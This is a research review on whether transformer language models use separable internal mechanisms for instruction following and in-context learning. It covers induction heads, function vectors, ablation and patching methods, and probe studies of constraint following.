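# Are instruction following and in-context learning implemented by separable mechanisms in transformer language models?

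## What are instruction following and in-context learning, and what would make their mechanisms separable?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It can take up a new task with no change to the network, so long as the text it receives, the prompt, makes clear which task the user wants. Someone who wants the capital of Egypt can describe the task in words:

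> Map a country to its capital: Egypt

Or they can leave the task unnamed and give worked examples of it:

> Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:

A capable model continues either prompt with "Cairo", although the two prompts share little beyond the final query. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about a pair very similar to this one. Researchers disagree about whether the network reaches "Cairo" by the same internal route in both cases. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Causal Head Gating* that the two abilities rely on separable mechanisms. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found components that serve both kinds of prompt. Some of this disagreement is about the facts, and some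 arises because "separable" can mean several things.

### Two abilities, one overworked term

Instruction following means performing a task that the prompt describes in natural language. In-context learning (ICL) means inferring a task from input-output examples in the prompt. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same in both cases, so the "learning" in ICL lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. A prompt that describes the task is an instruction prompt, and one that gives examples of it is an example prompt.

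Researchers do not all use these definitions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, first describes in-context learning (ICL) as conditioning a model on an instruction, some examples, or both, but later uses the term for examples alone, typically 10 to 100 of them. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) count as ICL any case in which earlier text helps to predict later text, which includes following instructions and even working out what a pronoun refers to. Davidson and colleagues also use ICL for prompting with either instructions or examples. Under these broad definitions, instruction following is a kind of ICL, and the question becomes whether ICL has one mechanism or several. Nam and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use the term only for learning from examples, as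 does the rest of this report.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers updates that vector one after another. This running vector is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

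$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z_t^l$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^l$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_t^l$ is the output of its feed-forward block (often called an MLP). Each component adds to the stream, and none of them replaces it.

Attention heads move information between positions, while a feed-forward block works on one position at a time. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, a head weights its own and earlier positions, gathers information from their streams and adds the result to the stream at its own position. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it outputs "Cairo" if that token has the highest score. The word "capital", or the pairing of France with Paris, can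 affect that score only if attention heads carry that information to the final position, so most studies of the question compare heads. All heads pass information on through the residual stream, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that this stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

The largest GPT-3 model had 96 layers with 96 attention heads in each. Most experiments on instructions and examples use much smaller open-weight models, often with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and tasks with one-word answers. Their results may not carry over to frontier systems or to long, open-ended work.

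A base model has only been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to do what users ask. Lampinen and colleagues point out that base models respond to instructions to some degree, and that Brown and colleagues used prompts such as "Translate English to French" with the untuned GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they write that ICL appears in base models while instruction following requires the further training.

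### How researchers test what a component does

An attention head can be active during a task without contributing to it. To test whether it contributes, researchers intervene on the head and check whether the model's answer changes.

The crudest method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. A researcher gives the model "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:", sets one head's output to zero, and checks whether the model still answers "Cairo". Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) give a similar example in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* If zeroing a neuron stops a model from recalling a country's capital, the neuron played a role in the recall. They also warn that this test can mislead. Activations are seldom exactly zero normally, so zeroing one can push the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the answer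 may fail for that reason alone. Substituting the component's average output disrupts the network less but carries some of the same risk.

Ablation can also make a head that contributes to the answer look unimportant, because later layers may compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and found that a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, partly replacing what was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a figure of about 70% for this compensation.

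Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activity of some component, then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites that component's activity with the saved copy. The choice of prompts determines what this can reveal. If they are "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of Egypt is", only the country differs, so patching finds components that track the country. Replacing the first prompt with "The currency of Egypt is" changes the task instead, so patching finds components that track the task. For comparing instructions with examples, a useful second prompt is a bare "Egypt:", which specifies no task. If patching in activity from an example prompt makes the model answer "Cairo", that activity carried the task. Yang and colleagues ran this experiment with a bare "Japan:", patching in activity averaged over many prompts so that it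 would convey the task without any particular answer.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Putting good activity into a run that lacks the task tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting spoiled activity into a working run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If two heads each supply the whole task signal, restoring either is enough, but spoiling one changes nothing because the other remains. If the model needs both heads, spoiling either breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not restore the answer. Many researchers therefore look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that suffices for a behaviour when they ablate everything outside it.

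Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. Davidson and colleagues steer with function vectors, which are sums of the average outputs of selected heads. If the model completes a bare "Egypt:" with "Cairo" when such a vector is added, it can use the vector as a statement of the task. This does not show that the model relies on that vector when it processes an ordinary prompt.

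### From prompt to answer in four steps

A model has to do several things to get from either prompt to "Cairo", and the literature divides them up in overlapping ways. Lampinen and colleagues describe learning from examples as inferring a relation and then applying it to a new case. Nam and colleagues distinguish between working out that the task is "give the opposite" and producing the opposite. Yang and colleagues distinguish between representing a task and executing it. Combining these distinctions gives four steps.

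1. Reading the prompt: building up what each token means in its setting, for instance that "capital" here means a city and not money or a large letter.
2. Inferring the task: settling that the user wants capitals.
3. Holding a representation of the task: keeping "capital of" in some form that later layers can use.
4. Executing the task: applying it to Egypt and producing "Cairo".

A network has to carry out every step in the list, but it may not use separate components for each one. Nam and colleagues suspect that it does not, and suggest that some heads that execute a task also help to represent it.

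We should expect instruction following and in-context learning to share some components whether or not their mechanisms are separable. Answering either prompt requires the same fact about Egypt, and the model probably doesn't store each capital twice. A head that retrieves "Cairo" under both prompts is therefore weak evidence against separability. The components that read the prompt will overlap too. When Hanna and colleagues extracted circuits for ten different tasks in each of five models, every circuit included every feed-forward block, so any two tasks posed in text are likely to share those blocks.

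At the inference step, by contrast, we would expect the mechanisms to differ. The example prompt above fits "name the largest city" as well as "name the capital", because Tokyo and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries. A query about Egypt would not show which task the model inferred, because Cairo is also both, but a query about Turkey would, because the capital is Ankara and the largest city is Istanbul. The instruction prompt has no such ambiguity. Yang and colleagues, who argue for shared machinery, also think this early stage probably differs, since examples convey the task implicitly and instructions state it. It is much harder to predict whether the two routes then converge, so that the model represents "capital of" in the same form in both cases.

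### Four senses of "separable"

Someone who says that the mechanisms are separable could mean any of these:

1. Different components: the heads that matter for example prompts are mostly not the heads that matter for instruction prompts.
2. Different representations: the network encodes "capital of" in one form after examples and in another after an instruction.
3. Independent impairment: it is possible to knock out either ability and leave the other working.
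4. Different algorithms: the network carries out a different sequence of operations in the two cases.

None of these guarantees the others. For example, one group of heads could handle the examples and another the instruction, while both add the same "capital of" vector to the residual stream at the final position. The components would differ but the representation would be shared, and later layers could not distinguish the two cases because they receive only the sum. One head can also write different things on different occasions, so finding the same head at work under two prompts does not establish that it does the same thing in both. Yang and colleagues describe a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output translates into words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and into words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

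Low overlap between the components used for instructions and those used for examples also means little without scores for other pairs of tasks to compare it with. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the total number of connections in either circuit. Naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to are almost the same task, but their circuits scored only 0.43. The median across all pairs of tasks was 0.11.

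In the same study, two reasonable measures gave different answers to whether tasks of grammar and word form use different machinery from tasks of reasoning and factual recall. Circuit overlap barely separated the two groups. Grammatical circuits had a median overlap of 0.15 with each other and 0.11 with the rest. The researchers then ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's normal performance it recovered. Median recovery was 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups, and 0.01 and 0.05 between them. These values are small, but they show a grouping that overlap had missed, and the grouping was clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis on whole components and on single neurons.

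Independent impairment is the oldest test. Its standard form is the double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs ability A but spares ability B, and another does the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who defined it in 1955 for patients with brain injuries in different places. Teuber saw that a dissociation in one direction proves little. If ablating some attention heads ruins the answer to "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:" but not the answer to the instruction prompt, example prompts may just depend more heavily on a mechanism that both use. A second ablation with the reverse effect makes that explanation hard to defend.

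Davies argues that separate modules are at most the best explanation of a double dissociation and must be weighed against rival explanations, whereas Teuber called double dissociation "conclusive proof". Inferring separate modules also assumes that the undamaged parts keep working as before, and the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed casts some doubt on that assumption for transformers. A double dissociation can arise without separate modules. *Double dissociation without modularity* examines a network, published by Plaut and Shallice in 1993, that pronounces words by way of their meaning and has no separable components. Damage to it still produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract ones.

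*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of heads in language models whose removal yields answers like those of Broca's aphasia (halting, ungrammatical speech) with sets whose removal yields answers like those of Wernicke's (fluent speech that makes little sense). Across 13 comparisons, the two kinds of sets had 517 heads in common, about three times the 165 expected by chance. This shows that distinct impairments can come from heavily overlapping sets of heads, but it is not a double dissociation in Teuber's sense, because the impairments are two ways of failing and not two tasks.

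This could happen with Egypt if every head contributes to the answer under both prompts, some a little more under one and some a little more under the other. Ablating one mixture of heads could drop "Cairo" from first place to second under the example prompt only, and ablating another could do so under the instruction prompt only. Accuracy counts only the top answer, so a graded difference would look like the total loss of one ability. The reverse failure is also possible if the two prompts use quite different heads but ablating either set does no visible harm because other heads make up for the loss.

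Algorithms are the hardest of the four to identify. A model given examples might compare the pairs, discard every relation that fails one of them, and apply the remaining relation to Egypt. Given an instruction, it might go straight from the word "capital" to the relation. These would be different algorithms even if the same heads carried out both. Two separate groups of heads could also run the same algorithm. Researchers would then find different components, and perhaps a clean double dissociation, even though the model solves the problem in only one way. A list of important heads cannot distinguish these cases, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads matter but not what they compute. To find that out, researchers have to trace the information through the network, from "Tokyo" and "Paris" to the final position.

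## How does a model infer a task from examples?

The best-known early account of how examples affect a model's answer relies on copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads, a simple kind of attention head, might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. Later experiments suggested that other heads play a larger role, at least for tasks like naming a capital.

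### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". More generally, if token B followed token A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes B more likely. Two heads in different layers produce this effect together:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies across what that token was. The position of "sat" now carries the information "comes after cat".
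2. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to any position that carries "comes after cat". That position holds "sat", and the head copies it forward and raises its score.

A single layer could not do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the first step adds some. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output raises that token's score.

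A model cannot complete "Japan: Tokyo; France: Paris; Egypt:" by literal copying, because "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt. An attention head that matched the final colon with the earlier colons would promote "Tokyo" and "Paris", both wrong. Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed a looser version, in which the head matches similar tokens and promotes something similar to what followed them. They found that some heads that copy literally also do this in translation. But promoting "something similar to Tokyo" doesn't explain how the model chooses Cairo over Lima, which is also a capital.

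Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed during a narrow window early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement occurred. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their case preliminary and indirect. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as testing whether it can learn a task from examples.

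### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for something inside the model that specifies the task. They averaged the residual stream at the last token over many example prompts for antonyms, then added that average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, while it processed a word with no examples. GPT-J produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To isolate a stronger signal, they worked out which attention heads supplied it:

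1. Run the model on a set $P_\tau$ of good example prompts for a task $\tau$, all of which it answers correctly, and average the output $a_h$ of each head $h$ at the final position:

$$\bar a_h^{\tau} = \frac{1}{|P_\tau|}\sum_{p \in P_\tau} a_h(p)$$

2. Shuffle the answers to make uninformative prompts, such as "Japan: Lima; France: Tokyo; Peru: Paris; Egypt:". The layout and the words stay the same, but the pairs no longer show the relation.
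3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$:

$$\text{score}(h, \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\tau})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

4. Average each head's score over all shuffled prompts and all tasks, and keep the set $A$ of heads with the highest averages.
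5. Sum the average outputs of those heads to get the function vector for the task:

$$v_\tau = \sum_{h \in A} \bar a_h^{\tau}$$

6. Add $v_\tau$ to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, typically about a third of the way through the layers.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the vectors have three entries instead of the thousands in a real model. On the shuffled prompt above, the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10. Restoring head 1's average output raises this to 0.25, so head 1 scores 0.15. On another shuffled prompt it scores 0.05, for an average of 0.10. Head 2 averages 0.08 and head 3 averages zero, so we keep heads 1 and 2. If their average outputs on capital prompts are (2, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), the function vector is their sum, (3, −1, 1). For the prompt "Egypt:" alone, the stream at the chosen layer might be (0, 4, 1). Adding the function vector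 gives (3, 3, 2), which the later layers then process.

Because step 4 averages over tasks, the same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2 model (70 billion parameters). Across six tasks, adding the vector to a query with no examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2. With shuffled examples, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 90.8% in GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% in Llama 2. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can restore.

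The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with Amsterdam when the country-capital vector was added. The vector is more than a list of likely answers. It decodes to words such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", but a substitute vector built to match its top 100 words reached only 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. For antonyms, the substitute reached 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector specifies the task and that later layers still have to carry it out.

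Like any steering result, this does not show whether the model depends on these heads when it has good examples. Todd and colleagues say that function vectors do not yet fully explain in-context learning.

### Which heads does few-shot accuracy depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that dependence by ablation. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the open Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and the smallest Llama 2. Every head got two scores. The function-vector score was the one in step 3 above. For the induction score, they gave the model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and added up the attention that the head paid from each repeated token to the token that had come next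 the first time:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector scores.

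This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. If we remove the top 10% of heads by induction score, accuracy may fall because some of them are also function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by "exclusion". They kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and likewise kept the top induction heads when removing function-vector heads.

They removed between 1% and 20% of heads, replacing each one's output with its average over the task data, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had identified the function-vector heads using 26 other tasks. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two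 types of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the ablations with the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now did more damage than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank in larger models. The earlier work had therefore mostly measured something other than the ability to infer a task. Ordinary documents repeat names and phrases, and a head that copies them will probably improve predictions late in a text without helping the model infer a task such as "capital of". Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of metric explains more of the conflict than the correlation between the scores or the small size of the models in earlier studies.

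I would add one reservation about the comparison itself: it slightly favours function-vector heads.

The score for those heads measures their effect on answers to example prompts, whereas the induction score measures an attention pattern on random tokens. We should therefore expect the first score to pick out heads that matter for few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but does not remove it. But the bias does not explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

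Ablating a whole group of heads can also hide what individual heads do. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) separated candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers", which support the right answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In one case, removing the writers cut the odds of the right answer by about a fifth, removing the cancellers raised them by about a third, and removing both left them almost unchanged. Removing cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and task. But the models were poor at these tasks (one rose from 54.6% to 61.4% on a choice between two answers), so the finding may not hold where a model does the task well.

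### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads through the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

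One explanation is that the model learns to copy first, and some of the copying heads later develop into function-vector heads. This doesn't account for the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Another is that function-vector heads combine induction with a second mechanism, and their induction scores fall as the second mechanism develops. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation but present it as a conjecture.

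*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tests how much models need induction heads as a stepping stone. Its training method, Hapax, ignores the model's errors on any token that an induction head could have predicted, so training rewards copying less. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, but they could still learn tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Strong induction heads are therefore not a precondition for this kind of learning. Since some induction heads remained, a weaker form of the stepping-stone account could still be right.

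### Recognising the possible answers and learning the mapping

GPT-J's 39.1% accuracy on shuffled examples suggests another division, between identifying the possible answers and learning which answer goes with which input. A list of capitals paired with the wrong countries still shows that the answer should be a capital. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate heads behind these two abilities. They use "task recognition" to mean identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews, and "task learning" to mean learning which reviews get which label. Task recognition is only part of what this report calls task inference.

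Each label $y$ has an output vector $w_y$, which the model compares with the final residual stream to score that label. If $a$ is a head's output at the final position, $P$ projects it onto the space spanned by the label vectors, and $y$ is the correct label, the two scores are

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y}\; a^{\top}(w_y - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

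A head scores high on task recognition (TR) if much of its output concerns the labels, whichever label it favours. It scores high on task learning (TL) if the label-related part of its output favours the correct label over the others.

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, and report mainly on Llama-3-8B. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. The model still answered "positive" or "negative", but more often chose the wrong one. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of head do partly separate jobs. Accuracy alone could not show a double dissociation, because an answer that is not a valid label cannot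 be correct.

Changing the prompts gave further support. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, removing learning heads made almost no difference, while removing recognition heads still severely impaired performance. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", removing recognition heads had little effect. This second result is harder to interpret because the model still had to restrict its answers to 0 and 1. Other components must have recognised those labels, so the recognition heads found with the original labels may be less general than the name implies.

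In these experiments, induction heads overlapped strongly with recognition heads, and removing the induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Yang, Cho and Inoue note that the top induction heads include high-ranking recognition heads, and the exclusion control is meant to address this kind of overlap. The tasks also differ. In classification, the right answer is usually already in the prompt as the label of an earlier example, so a head that copies labels is useful, but such a head doesn't help with naming capitals.

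### When the task representation forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that a model builds up its representation of the task only at certain tokens, rather than steadily as it reads more examples. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, prompts in which each question followed "Q:" and each answer followed "A:". They patched the residual stream at one token and one layer into the matching place in a prompt with no examples.

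Copying activity from the colon just before the answer into another run of the model usually made that run perform the task, and worked better when the original prompt had more examples. Copying from the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" or the line break almost always failed. However, once the prompt had included one complete example, a simple classifier could use the activity at nearly any of these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the model was performing. So the other tokens generally contained information about the task, but rarely in a form that another run could use. The main results also held in Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

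Copying activity from the final colon did not always transfer the whole task. For two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three items, copying from a prompt with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reached with the examples themselves. When an answer consisted of several different subtasks, the copied activity usually supported only the first. Li and colleagues copied activity at one token and one layer at a time, so they may have missed parts of a representation spread across several tokens or layers. The choice of token matters when comparing examples with instructions, because a study could miss a shared representation by looking for it a few tokens too early.

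### Several processes under one name

The evidence so far points to in-context learning being several processes, whose importance depends on the task. The most detailed account of one case is by Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, who studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Their prompts labelled sentences with arbitrary words, for example "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, so the models could not have known the mapping in advance. In Qwen3-4B, the computation runs roughly as follows:

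1. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label after it. The position of "bar" now carries "complaint".
2. At the end of the prompt, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 "reader" heads attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them forward. They are induction heads that match on meaning instead of on identical tokens.
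4. A separate signal registers whether any label has appeared more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
5. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Removing 20 of the reader heads roughly halved the odds of the right label over the wrong one, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single reader head was necessary. Removing 24 brake heads raised the odds about fourfold but left the model biased towards the most recent label. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", a little over half of the model's preference for the right label came from the examples. The rest came from the words' meanings, through components outside this circuit.

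Here something close to the original induction head accounts for much of the model's performance, because the answer is in the prompt. Arithmetic seems to use yet another set of heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2+2=5", and finds a set of heads that each write part of a "+1" function at the equals sign. Todd and colleagues' procedure for finding function-vector heads selects none of them.

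Models may also handle familiar and unfamiliar tasks differently. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on synthetic data, including rolls from a fixed collection of loaded dice. Given rolls from a die in the collection, a model estimated which die it was likely to be. Given rolls from a new die, it could estimate the odds from the rolls, if training had included enough different dice. The two methods used nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Naming capitals looks like the first case and learning "foo" and "bar" like the second, although Yan and colleagues showed this separation only in their small models.

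A study's choice of which of these processes represents in-context learning could determine in advance how separate instruction following appears. An instruction prompt contains no labelled examples, so Gao and Gao's readers would have nothing to match, and a comparison based on them would almost certainly find two mechanisms. Function-vector heads allow a fairer test, because an instruction could in principle lead the model to write the same vector that examples do.

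## Is instruction following itself a single mechanism?

Like in-context learning, instruction following may not be a single mechanism. The instruction "Name the capital of Egypt, in lower-case letters" specifies both a task and a format for the answer, and a model could use quite different mechanisms to handle each.

### Naming a task and constraining an answer

An instruction that names a task, such as "give the antonym", determines what counts as a correct answer. An instruction that sets a constraint adds a condition to a request that is already complete. For example, adding "Format the output as JSON" to "List some facts about Lionel Messi" restricts only how the facts appear. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) use "instruction" only in this second sense, so that they can study instruction following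 separately from the knowledge an answer requires. The boundary is not sharp, since they count "respond in Urdu" as a constraint even though "translate this into Urdu" names a task.

The studies that compare instructions with ICL (Nam and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues) use instructions that name a task. Much of the research on instruction following alone uses instructions that set constraints, so its results are only indirect evidence for the comparison.

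Some evidence suggests that models treat the two kinds of instruction differently. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models to judge the same texts in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as yes or no. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were acceptable English, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed belonged to the circuits for both formats, 9 only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes/no circuit. They defined format-specific heads as those the two circuits did not share, so almost any comparison would have produced some. These heads were typically in late layers, near the output, which is better evidence than their existence that the model first forms a judgement and then fits it to the format.

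### What a probe measures

Most of the evidence on constraints comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe takes an activation vector $h$, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that, say, a response obeys its instruction. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new cases, the information was present in $h$ in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The model may still make no use of it.

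A probe's failure to transfer between instructions is harder to interpret. Suppose one component writes +1 into some entry of the residual stream when a word named in the prompt appears in the response, and −1 when it does not. Then +1 means that the response obeyed if the instruction was "include the word dog", but disobeyed if it was "do not use the word dog". A probe trained on the first instruction would get every case of the second wrong, and no single weight on that entry would work for both. The two instructions would appear to have nothing in common, although the same component detects the word in both.

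A linear probe can also miss information that is present in a more complicated form. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, would succeed on a problem, based on its activity before it answered. In one setting with long reasoning, the linear probes scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while small neural networks given the same activity scored 0.76.

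### Nine constraints and no common signal

The most direct test of a universal mechanism is by Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They studied three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each of the nine tasks was a constraint or close to one: character count, word count, including a word, excluding a word, JSON format, topic, sentiment, formal or informal register, and toxicity. For each prompt, they collected responses that did and did not meet the constraint, ran the text through the model, and trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of response.

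In the first comparison, a general probe trained on all nine tasks consistently did worse than separate probes trained on each task. If a single internal signal marked "constraint met", one probe should have been able to find it. Some loss is expected, though, because a general probe has to fit nine kinds of data with the same weights.

Next they tested whether a probe trained on one task worked on another. Transfer was weak and occurred mostly between tasks that require similar skills, which fits a model that reuses particular skills where they apply. But the word-detecting component described above would also produce weak transfer between inclusion and exclusion, so weak transfer alone cannot rule out shared parts.

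The third test removed information from the model's activations using iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe relied on, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats. The deleted directions together form the subspace that carries the task's information. Rocchetti and Ferrara deleted one task's subspace and looked for damage to the others. The damage was sparse and often one-way, with task B depending on task A's information but not the reverse. If all nine tasks relied on a universal signal, deleting it should have damaged all of them. Because the responses were fixed in advance, the test shows what information the tasks share, but not whether a model without that information would stop following instructions.

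They also compared the subspaces directly and found no close match between any two tasks. The groupings varied between models. Character count grouped with no other task in Llama, but it grouped with word count and JSON format in Gemma. Excluding words tended to group with toxicity, perhaps because both involve keeping something out. Constraints on structure became readable in earlier layers than constraints on meaning.

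Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction following is the coordination of many linguistic skills. They make a good case against a single, linearly readable signal of compliance. Their claim about many skills has less support, since a stable set of skills should probably produce more similar groupings across models than they found. Nearly all the tests also use linear classifiers trained on the same activations, so they are less independent than they look. In terms of the four senses of "separable", the tests are evidence of different representations, but they provide little evidence about whether the same heads serve several constraints.

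Another difficulty is that the model under study was often processing responses it had not written, since four language models wrote many of them and others came from existing text collections. The probes therefore measured whether a model represents that a text meets a constraint, and producing such a text may depend on other mechanisms.

### Does the model prepare to obey before it starts writing?

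In Rocchetti and Ferrara's last test, probe accuracy stayed near chance while the model read the prompt, rose sharply when the response began, and peaked at its end. They infer that models monitor constraints as they write and do not plan for them beforehand.

The study's design makes the first half of that inference unsafe. To get fluent responses that violated the instructions, the study paired prompts with correct answers to different prompts, so a good 20-word sentence became a failed answer to a request for five words. The same request therefore appeared with both successes and failures. A transformer's activity at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so activity during the prompt contained almost no information that could distinguish successes from failures. The probe would have been near chance there even if the model had planned its whole answer.

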